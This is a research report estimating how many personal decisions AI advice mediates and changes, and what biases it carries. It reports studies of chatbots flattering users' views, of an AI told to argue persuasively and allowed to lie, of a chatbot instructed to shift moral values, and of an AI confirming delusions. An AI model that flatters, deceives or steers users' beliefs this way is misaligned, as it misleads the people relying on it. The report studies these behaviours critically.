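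Shopping is one test of what people do when agents are available. According to Wahba, 54% of US adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions. The second figure is close to Yonder's 20%. Yet *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that over half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, while agents placed about one order in 6,150.

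AI agents also account for a small share of payments. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe, a payment processor, recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents over the 2025 Black Friday weekend, out of $40 billion in total payments. That is one dollar in 2,000, a larger share than the one order in 6,150, apparently because agents place larger orders. On the network of online merchants in Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), the average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

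These numbers are tiny but growing quickly. Forter recorded 197 times as many agent orders as in the previous year's peak season. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called agent buying "a three-month-old technology". We can't infer much about 2030 from a low share this early, but it does show that what people say they are willing to do is a poor guide to what they will do in the next year or two, and that people can rely on AI for advice while still doing the buying themselves.

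### A formula and three scenarios

To estimate how many decisions AI could mediate for each user, we can multiply the number of occasions on which the person faces a choice by the share of those choices they put to an AI, then add up the results for health, money and daily life:

AI-mediated decisions a year = (health choices × share) + (money choices × share) + (daily-life choices × share)

The current total should be between 50 and 80 consultations a year for the average user. Health accounts for about 18, counting one for each day the user asks about it. Roughly a fifth of users ask about money in a given month, so the average user asks in two or three months of the year, and four consultations a year is a reasonable guess. If daily life adds another 44, the total is 66.

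We have to assume the number of choice occasions, because nobody has a good count of how many decisions people make. The model uses 90 a year for health, 100 for money and 2,200 (about six a day) for daily life. These are meant to be choices a person would notice and might briefly think about. If the true number for daily life were twice as high, the share of those choices that AI currently mediates would be half as high, and the total it currently mediates would stay the same.

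The scenarios below illustrate what would follow from different assumptions about 2030. They cover people who use AI every week. All the shares in the last two columns are invented.

| | Now | Substitution only | Strong new demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 90 × 20% = 18 | 90 × 40% = 36 | 120 × 60% = 72 |
| Money | 100 × 4% = 4 | 100 × 15% = 15 | 200 × 40% = 80 |
| Daily life | 2,200 × 2% = 44 | 2,200 × 5% = 110 | 2,200 × 25% = 550 |
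| Total a year | 66 | 161 | 702 |
| Compared with now | 1 | 2.4 times | 10.6 times |

In the **substitution-only** scenario, AI takes over many of the questions that people now put to search engines, friends and professionals, but people seek advice no more often than before. Consultations with AI rise to about 160 per person a year, or three a week. Most of the increase comes from daily life, even though AI's share there rises only from 2% to 5%. If that share stayed at 2%, the total would be 95 a year.

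**Strong new demand.** People ask AI about many choices they used to make alone. They also face more choices about health and money, because AI points out options they would have missed. This rebound effect adds only 58 consultations. The total depends mainly on the assumption that people ask an AI about a quarter of their daily-life choices, since each percentage point adds 22 consultations a year. If they asked about 10%, the total would be about 370.

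A **standing agent** keeps working after the user has set it up. It might reorder groceries, decide which emails can wait, move £40 into savings and turn the heating down. If it makes 10 to 50 small choices a day, that adds 3,650 to 18,250 AI-mediated decisions a year, hardly any of which would involve a consultation. Adding these to the substitution scenario brings the total to roughly 58 to 280 times the current figure.

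This last scenario depends on two shaky assumptions. The first is how many people have such an agent. If 20% of users do, in line with the answers to Yonder's survey, the agents add an average of 730 to 3,650 decisions per user. If 2% do, they add 73 to 365. The second is what counts as a decision. An agent that checks savings rates every morning and moves the money twice a year could be counted as making two decisions a year or 365. The higher count is defensible, because leaving the money where it is can be a mistake, but it implies much more growth than the saver would notice.

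### Published forecasts

None of the published forecasts predicts consultations per person, but three bear on the scenarios. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing company Accenture Song, says agents could make 10% of US purchases over the next Black Friday and Cyber Monday, up from less than 1% this year. This is one executive's opinion, and it looks too high. Agents' share of orders would have to grow more than 600-fold in a year, from one in 6,150 to one in ten. Another 197-fold increase, like the one on Forter's network, would bring it to only about 3%.

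The forum post *Can/should we automate most human decisions, pre-AGI?* makes a bolder guess, that about $100 billion of technical work over 20 years could produce software that outperforms most people on their top 10,000 decisions a year. That is about 27 decisions a day, in the middle of the range for standing agents. The author wrote the post in about five hours and calls the estimate "incredibly rough ballparking". The estimate also covers only what software could do well, and people may not hand over a decision just because software would make it better.

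Mills's forecast is based on the most evidence, including 140 written submissions, eight focus groups and the Yonder survey. It is also the most cautious, and it does not estimate how many people will delegate by 2030. The stages it describes are plausible, but many of the people consulted work for firms building or selling these services.

### What could slow the growth

Distrust is the most obvious limit on the use of AI advice, and some of it is deserved. Visa had 22 personal agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to Wahba. Many agents didn't ask questions that a shop assistant would have, such as whether the television was for gaming. Better models will probably fix much of this by 2030. Distrust about data and motives may last longer, since 68% of people in Yonder's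 survey worry about misuse of their data and 24% say nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services.

Liability is a harder problem, because it adds a cost that a better model cannot remove entirely. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup does not let outside AI agents log into customers' accounts, and that Bank of America is restricting them until it has worked out who is liable for payments they authorise. JPMorgan Chase has said it will block them too. Some customers get around such rules by giving an agent their login details, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. But *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) describes banks' warnings that customers could have to pay for an agent's mistakes. If a free agent has a 1% chance of losing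 £2,000 that nobody will refund, using it has an expected cost of £20.

The banks have another reason to object, having told US regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more. Such transfers would be good for savers, so if the restrictions last, they may hold back some of the most useful delegation along with the riskiest.

Among the conditions people gave Yonder's researchers for adopting AI, the most common were protection if something goes wrong (32%) and evidence of accuracy (30%). Convenience mattered less. This suggests that making agents cheaper or easier to use won't be enough to get people to trust them with their money.

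Limited attention is a weaker constraint than it seems. At three minutes each, 702 consultations would take 35 hours a year, or about six minutes a day, which people could easily find. They are less likely to think of asking, because habit settles most small choices. Someone who buys the same bread every week doesn't wonder which loaf is best. The assumption that people will ask an AI about a quarter of their daily-life choices therefore seems too high, unless the AI starts offering advice unprompted. Habit could also keep people using an agent. Once it has ordered their groceries for a year, going back to doing it by hand would take effort.

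People also want to make some choices themselves. "At the end of the day, it's my decision," a member of one of the FCA's focus groups said about money. Many people enjoy shopping, and Landymore quotes a marketing director who says it is "not really a problem to be solved". But people who want to make a choice themselves can still ask for advice on it, as the Black Friday shoppers did.

Most of these brakes therefore slow delegation more than consultation. By 2030, a regular user seems more likely to consult AI a few hundred times a year than either 161 or 702 times. The range for standing agents is so wide that a single estimate would be misleading. Their growth depends less on the price of advice than on whether banks give them access and who pays for their mistakes.

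## How far do people follow what an AI advises?

People who already have an opinion typically move a third to a half of the way towards advice, whether it comes from a person or an AI. But much of an AI's advice matches what people would have done anyway, so it probably changes the decision in only 0 to 20 of every 100 consultations, and 10 is a reasonable working figure. The share can be much higher when people are unsure and the AI is trying to persuade them.

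### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists usually measure the influence of advice with a judge-advisor experiment. The "judge" is the participant who has to decide, and the "advisor" is another person or a machine. The participant first makes an estimate alone, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees the advisor's estimate and gives a final one, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. Researchers use the three numbers to calculate the weight on advice:

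weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a worker thinks she should pay £300 a month into her pension. An AI suggests £500, and she settles on £380. She has moved £80 of the £200 between her figure and the AI's, so the weight she gave the AI's advice is 80 ÷ 200 = 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at £300 and 1 if she had moved to £500.

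Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the advisor sounded expert. Age and gender made no difference. When two estimates are independent and about equally good, their average is usually more accurate than either, so moving halfway would be sensible. Most people move less than that, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes the discounting to people's confidence in their first judgement combined with little trust in the advice.

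People give AI advice about as much weight as human advice. In a forecasting experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. Both figures fall between Bailey's results for neutral and expert advisors.

The average weight people give to advice can hide very different behaviour. If three savers in ten adopt the AI's figure completely and the other seven ignore it, the average is 0.3, the same as if all ten had moved 30% of the way towards it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate the mix of colours in a display over many rounds, with a machine's recommendation each time. The most common strategy was a simple compromise between the person's estimate and the machine's. But they also describe earlier work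 by Soll and Larrick in which many answers had a weight of exactly 0 or 1, meaning that people ignored the advice or adopted it completely. When people can choose only one option, such as a single pension fund, they cannot compromise, so researchers count how many switch to the advisor's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this measure the switch fraction.

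The judge-advisor method fits real consultations imperfectly. It requires a first estimate, and many people ask a chatbot because they don't have one. A worker with no idea what to pay into her pension may take the AI's number. Participants also usually get advice they didn't request, which people resist more than advice they asked for. Both problems suggest that people could give advice more weight outside the laboratory. The formula also divides by zero when the advice matches the first estimate, so it leaves out people whom the AI reassures into carrying out a plan they might otherwise have dropped.

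### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Before chatbots, researchers disagreed about whether people trust machines too little or too much. Love and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which participants could use either their own forecast or an algorithm's. Seeing a mistake reduced people's trust more when the algorithm made it than when a human made the same one. This became known as *algorithm aversion*. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes a related result, that people adjust less towards the same advice when it is labelled as statistical than when it is labelled as human.

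In 2019, Logg and colleagues found the reverse, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. The type of task explains part of the disagreement. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research as showing that people readily rely on AI for numerical estimates and directions, but resist it on subjective questions, especially ethical ones.

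*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. The idea comes from research on pilots, doctors and soldiers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people skip checks most often when they have a lot to attend to. Automation bias can coexist with algorithm aversion, because a doctor who would lose faith in a system after seeing it fail may be too busy to notice the failure.

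Newer studies weaken the idea that people resist machines on ethical questions. Leib and colleagues had people roll a die in private and report the result, with higher numbers earning more money. Some first read brief advice written by a person or by GPT-J, an early and fairly weak language model. Advice to lie made people lie more, but advice to be honest had no effect. The results were the same for human and AI advice, whether or not people were told which they were reading.

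Unlike these earlier machines, chatbots explain themselves in fluent prose and answer follow-up questions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* suggests that this fluency makes their advice more credible. Testing that requires real conversations, which researchers have only recently begun to study on a large scale.

### A trial of advice on personal problems

The largest relevant trial comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of UK adults. In July 2025, each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about it and then had a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

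The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three changes to the chatbot's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether they included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and said whether they had followed the advice.

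Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, which received advice about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. Among those who discussed a problem, the share was 77.7% when the chatbot had their personal details and 73.6% when it did not. Stressing safety or asking for specific actions had no reliable effect. The personalisation effect is small, but the chatbot had only a few questionnaires to work with, far less information than it would have with access to someone's bank accounts or medical records.

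People did not become more cautious as the stakes rose. More than 60% followed advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes, based on how much the action would matter, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed it.

The advice did not produce a lasting gain in well-being. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and other matters into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported feeling better, but so did those who followed advice about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better afterwards.

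The chatbot seldom gave dangerous advice. A second AI model screened each message, and the system replaced any that it flagged before participants could see them. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, just under 1%, would have seen at least one. The true rate may be higher, because the review would have missed any harmful messages that the screening model didn't flag. The professionals who rated the examples used to train that model also often disagreed about what was harmful. The model looked for bad advice one message at a time, so it would have missed a slight lean towards one kind of choice.

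The control group also talked to a chatbot, but about their hobbies, so the gap of 16 percentage points between the two groups measures how much more often people said they followed advice about their problems than advice about their hobbies. It does not measure the share of people whose decisions the AI changed. To find out how many would have acted anyway, the trial would have needed a group with similar problems and no chatbot.

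### A decision with real money

In a more recent experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to make a binding choice about how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant in a live text chat. A third group decided without advice.

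| | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Human advice | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| No advice | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Yet participants rated the AI 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness, against 4.35 for the human advisors, and found its advice more convincing. They also said the AI had changed their minds slightly more than the humans had.

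Love and colleagues mention several earlier studies in which people's stated trust in a machine did not match how much they relied on it. Maier's results clearly show the same mismatch for chatbots, so surveys that find growing trust in AI are weak evidence that AI is changing more decisions.

### How both results can hold

Maier and colleagues recorded a choice as people made it, but Luettgau's participants reported afterwards what they had done, and those reports could overstate how often people followed the advice. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes in a paid study may feel she should have acted on its advice and say she did, or may remember her action as closer to the advice than it was.

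People who accurately report following advice may have planned to do the same thing anyway. This probably happens often, since chatbots tend to build on what users tell them. In Maier's experiment, the AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors (the next section discusses this tendency, called sycophancy). One result from Luettgau's trial suggests that advice may change decisions more often than this implies. People were more likely to follow advice they found surprising, and they are less likely to have already planned to do what such advice recommends. But the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, so this is only a correlation.

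The type of decision matters too. Most people already have a sense of how generous they want to be, and a chatbot can tell them little that would settle the question, whereas it can tell someone with back pain about an exercise she has never heard of. But the die-rolling experiment shows that advice can change what people do when money is involved, at least when it gives them an excuse for something they were already tempted to do.

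Another possible explanation, according to Maier and colleagues, is that the AI and human advisors recommended almost the same amounts. When the AI named a figure, it averaged £36.7, compared with £35.9 for the human advisors. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it adapted to the person it was talking to.

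In the weight-on-advice formula, the distance someone moves equals the weight multiplied by the gap between the advice and their first estimate, so even trusted advice has little effect when the gap is small. People without advice gave £30.40 on average, about £6.30 less than the AI's average suggestion, and the AI named an amount in 64% of conversations. With a weight of 0.4, the average donation should rise by about £1.60 (£6.30 × 0.4 × 0.64), an effect too small for the experiment to detect. This estimate is rough because it uses the no-advice group's average in place of the amounts the advised participants first had in mind.

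The experiment could easily have missed a sizeable effect of AI advice on donations. People who talked to the AI gave on average £4.60 (15%) less than those who had no advice. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the advice may have had no effect or may have cut donations by as much as a third. Reliably detecting a £4.60 difference would take around 420 people per group, roughly three times as many as the experiment had. The Bayesian analysis, which compares how well "no effect" and "some effect" explain the data, favoured "no effect" by only about 2.4 to 1 for this comparison.

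The averages could also hide changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. This probably did not happen much, since the amount people had in mind before the conversation very strongly predicted what they gave.

### When the advice is wrong

In both studies, most of the advice was reasonable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it isn't. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first three experiments the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to lie.

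The third experiment was the hardest test for the AI. In the final conversation, the researchers had it argue for the wrong answer to the question on which the participant was most confidently correct, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI had been either right in all four earlier conversations or wrong in all four. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the wrong answer at the end.

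| | AI right in the first four conversations | AI wrong in the first four conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted an AI that had been wrong four times at least as much as one that had been right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Feedback protected people from the unreliable AI. It also seems to have made them more trusting of the reliable one, which hurt them when that AI was wrong on the fifth question.

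The AI was even more persuasive when participants were unsure. In the second experiment, people had little confidence in their answers to the final question, and nobody received feedback. About 90% ended up agreeing with the AI, whatever its record. Around 40% would have switched by chance, because people who are close to guessing often change their answers, but about half switched because of the AI.

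People get no quick feedback on most advice about health and money. A worker who chooses a pension fund on an AI's recommendation may wait 30 years to see the result, and even then she won't know how the other funds would have suited her. If the AI recommends a recipe, she can taste the result that evening. People may therefore learn when to trust AI on minor choices such as recipes, but learn little about when to trust it on pensions.

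The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and this time every participant received feedback. People ended up with the answer the AI argued for in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisors. The AI's success also depended more on its record. In the final conversation, it persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time before, but only 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People penalized the AI for its mistakes more than they did a human, which resembles the original finding on algorithm aversion, but they could do so only because the researchers told them about the mistakes.

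These percentages are far higher than an ordinary consultation would produce. Jones and colleagues note that comparable studies of AI persuasion usually find shifts of about 10 percentage points. In their experiments, the AI was trying to win an argument, and the participants, mostly psychology students in the first three, had nothing to lose by changing their answers. A chatbot giving ordinary advice may be wrong by accident, but it would not usually invent evidence to defend a mistake.

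### When the reasons are bad or missing

On factual questions, explanations seem to affect whether people follow advice. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 42% of people switched to the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line hint that simply stated it.

On moral questions, the argument may matter much less. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. With an argument, 70% approved of pushing him when ChatGPT had advised it, and 27% when ChatGPT had advised against it. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The results were similar when the researchers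 attributed the advice to a human moral advisor.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of an unpleasant dilemma, so they take it and find reasons afterwards. They ran the experiment in May 2023 with advice that ChatGPT had written the previous December, but the chatbot's quality matters little because the recommendation alone worked just as well. A bigger limitation is that the question was hypothetical. People give up nothing when they agree that it would be right to push an imaginary stranger, unlike when they give away lottery winnings.

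*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, argues that stated reasons can shape moral judgements by making an AI seem unbiased and "ethically literate". The study compared an AI that gave reasons, an AI that gave none and a group of people. It is weaker evidence than the trolley experiment because it had only about 40 participants in each group.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated an AI's recommendation from the reasons it gave. They measured the values of 121 people and then showed them three AI advisors discussing everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The first advisor recommended the option that fitted the participant's values but gave reasons the participant cared less about. The second reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the other option.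 The third matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons. When asked which advisor they would consult, people chose the first 29% of the time, the second 40% and the third 31%.

So people don't only want an AI to agree with them, and they may even prefer a different answer if it starts from what they care about. But Park and colleagues measured which advisor people would ask, not whether the advice changed anyone's mind. In a later set of imagined tasks, participants could also refuse all three advisors, and they did so 12% of the time when the AI would only be consulted and 38% when it would act for them. This fits the survey evidence that people are warier of delegating to an AI than of asking it for advice.

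*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. The ratings moved by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, a large change, and the shift was larger still two weeks later. A chatbot without those instructions had no effect. Participants changed their ratings of how wrong the behaviour was, but not their views on how severely to punish it.

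### How many decisions does a consultation change?

A consultation changes a decision only if the AI suggests something other than what the person would have done and the person follows the suggestion. The average weight of 0.4 given to advice in judge-advisor experiments suggests that people follow differing advice roughly 40% of the time, assuming each person either adopts the advice fully or ignores it. Nobody has measured how often an AI's suggestion differs from what the user would have done. If it differs in a quarter of consultations, about 10 in 100 consultations change the decision, and if it differs in half, about 20 do.

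The lower end of the range must be zero because Maier's experiment is consistent with no effect. Luettgau's trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot narrow the range. The results from Jones and colleagues suggest that 35 to 50 people in 100 might change their answers when an AI sets out to persuade them and they get no feedback. That estimate is a better guide to what a manipulative system could do than to how people respond to everyday advice, such as which washing machine to buy.

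If 10 in 100 consultations change a decision, an average ChatGPT user's 50 to 80 consultations a year would change five to eight decisions. The full range is 0 to 16. If the same user consults AI 300 times a year by 2030, that rate would mean 30 changed decisions, though many of the additional ones would probably be small.

When the decision is an amount, a more useful measure is how much of an AI's error reaches the final choice. Suppose an AI's suggested pension contributions are all £10 a month too low. If people who already had a figure in mind give the advice a weight of 0.3 to 0.5, they would contribute £3 to £5 a month less on average than if the advice had been right. People who had no figure in mind could contribute the full £10 less.

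## What biases does AI advice carry in health, money and daily life?

AI advice is most clearly biased towards the person asking for it. In personal disputes, chatbots side with users far more often than other people do, and in health and money their answers depend heavily on what users say about themselves. Researchers have also measured narrower biases, such as inflated salary estimates for jobs in AI and a preference for products in the top row of an online shop's page. Whether these biases leave people worse off depends on what advice they would otherwise have had, and many would have had none.

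### Personal disputes

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, for sycophancy. They used 3,027 everyday requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting an old supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault.

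In the everyday cases, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, while the models did so about 87% of the time. The models also sided with 51% of the Reddit posters and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, this figure covers both the everyday requests and the Reddit posts. The human rate for the Reddit posts was 0%, so the 49% must be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase.

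The Reddit result probably overstates the bias because the forum had blamed every poster, so any random error by a model counted as sycophancy. The everyday cases don't have this problem, but the 87% figure excludes answers that took no side. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests, so it openly endorsed the user in about a quarter of all its answers.

Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read about an imaginary dispute. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of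 those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the advice came from a human changed their judgements.

These experiments compared an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one and had no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people to apologize. The researchers tried neutral answers, but readers often took them as approval.

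Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports much less sycophancy in real conversations. A Claude model graded about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The grader checked whether Claude gave in when challenged, praised too much or avoided speaking frankly. An answer can endorse a sensible plan without doing any of these, so the 9% isn't comparable with the 87% above. The grader may also miss faults it shares with the models it graded.

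Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic gives pushback as one reason. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users objected to an answer, compared with 9% where they didn't, and users objected in 21% of relationship conversations but only 15% of others. But pushback can't explain much of the gap. If objections have the same effect on every topic, the extra objections would raise the rate for relationships by only about half a percentage point, and that rate is about 18 points higher than the rate for all other topics combined. A likelier explanation, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude gets only one side of the story.

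Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations with this sort of pressure. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The test was demanding, because the new model had to continue real conversations where an earlier model had already been sycophantic. But selecting conversations where older models failed also favours the newer one, since some of those failures were probably due to chance. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between versions.

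### When advice could displace a person's judgement

Some people go beyond asking for advice and let a chatbot decide what is true or right. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

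A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next, so the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. The table gives the rates of severe potential from a summary by Anthropic.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
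| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. They made up less than 1% of conversations on software development, the most common topic.

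A high rating doesn't mean that anyone came to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation to seeing a doctor, who could disempower a patient because he controls her prescriptions and shapes how she understands her illness, but whether he does depends on how he acts. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

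The estimates of severe potential are less certain than they look. The AI grader came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a single level separates moderate from severe. Rare events are also hard to count with an imperfect grader. If the grader wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of belief, those errors would make up more than half of the cases it found.

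### Health

Health advice can be too cautious, which sends people to hospital with a cold, or not cautious enough, which keeps someone with a serious illness at home. In the best trial of ordinary people using chatbots, participants were not cautious enough, whether or not they had a chatbot.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

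All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. They chose the right action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those with and without a chatbot. But the odds of naming a relevant medical condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without a chatbot.

The models did much better without a person involved. Given the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time and the right action 56% of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message left out important information. Users also had trouble picking out the good suggestions, as only 34% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were relevant.

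Some of the errors were noise. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice, to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Missing information biases advice when people tend to leave out the same things. Someone who believes stress is causing her headaches may ask only whether stress could be the cause, as one participant did, and the answer will then be mostly about stress. People who struggle to describe their symptoms, perhaps because they are writing in a second language, would probably also get worse advice, even from a model with no prejudice against them.

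The three models in this trial date from 2024. Newer ones still make serious mistakes, according to *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026). It describes a test based on 100 clinical cases, in which the share of answers that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. These error rates don't show whether the models lean towards too much care or too little.

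Tools designed to assess symptoms may avoid some of the problems with open conversation, because they can prompt patients for details they wouldn't think to mention. Cotte and colleagues studied one such tool and found that its users became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately, according to a summary by Cheng En Xi (2026) on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine.

### Money and careers

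If two people both describe themselves as cautious investors, but one is 28 and the other retires next year, a good adviser would probably give them different portfolios. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether AI models take such differences into account. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and attitude to risk varied almost independently, then had GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 divide each client's money among 20 investment products.

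To find out which details mattered, the researchers fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the AI's choices from the client's profile. For most of the AI models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57 to 88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. For the largest version of GPT-5.4, the weight was more evenly spread.

Ross and Lo measure this concentration by squaring each detail's share of the weight and adding the results. The score is 0.1 if ten details matter equally and 1 if one detail carries all the weight. GPT-4o's advice on how much to put in shares scored 0.78, about what it would score if one detail carried 88% of the weight.

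Each portfolio may look sensible on its own, so this bias is hard to spot in a single answer. Ross and Lo object that legal standards for investment advice require an adviser to consider the client's full circumstances. They don't say that any portfolio was wrong, because good advisers disagree about the right one. Web search made the portfolios more diversified, but with the GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

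Other studies have found that AI models prefer particular investments. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, found that most models preferred large companies and contrarian strategies, which bet against recent trends. The models often kept to their first judgement when the evidence contradicted it. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven older models differed in the types of asset they favoured.

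The evidence on *home bias*, the habit of investing too much in one's own country, is mixed. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025) cites research suggesting that AI inherits this habit from people. But *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites a study in which models trained in the US made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms. The study attributes this to uneven training data. Perhaps the data included less of the bad news about Chinese companies because much of it was in Chinese.

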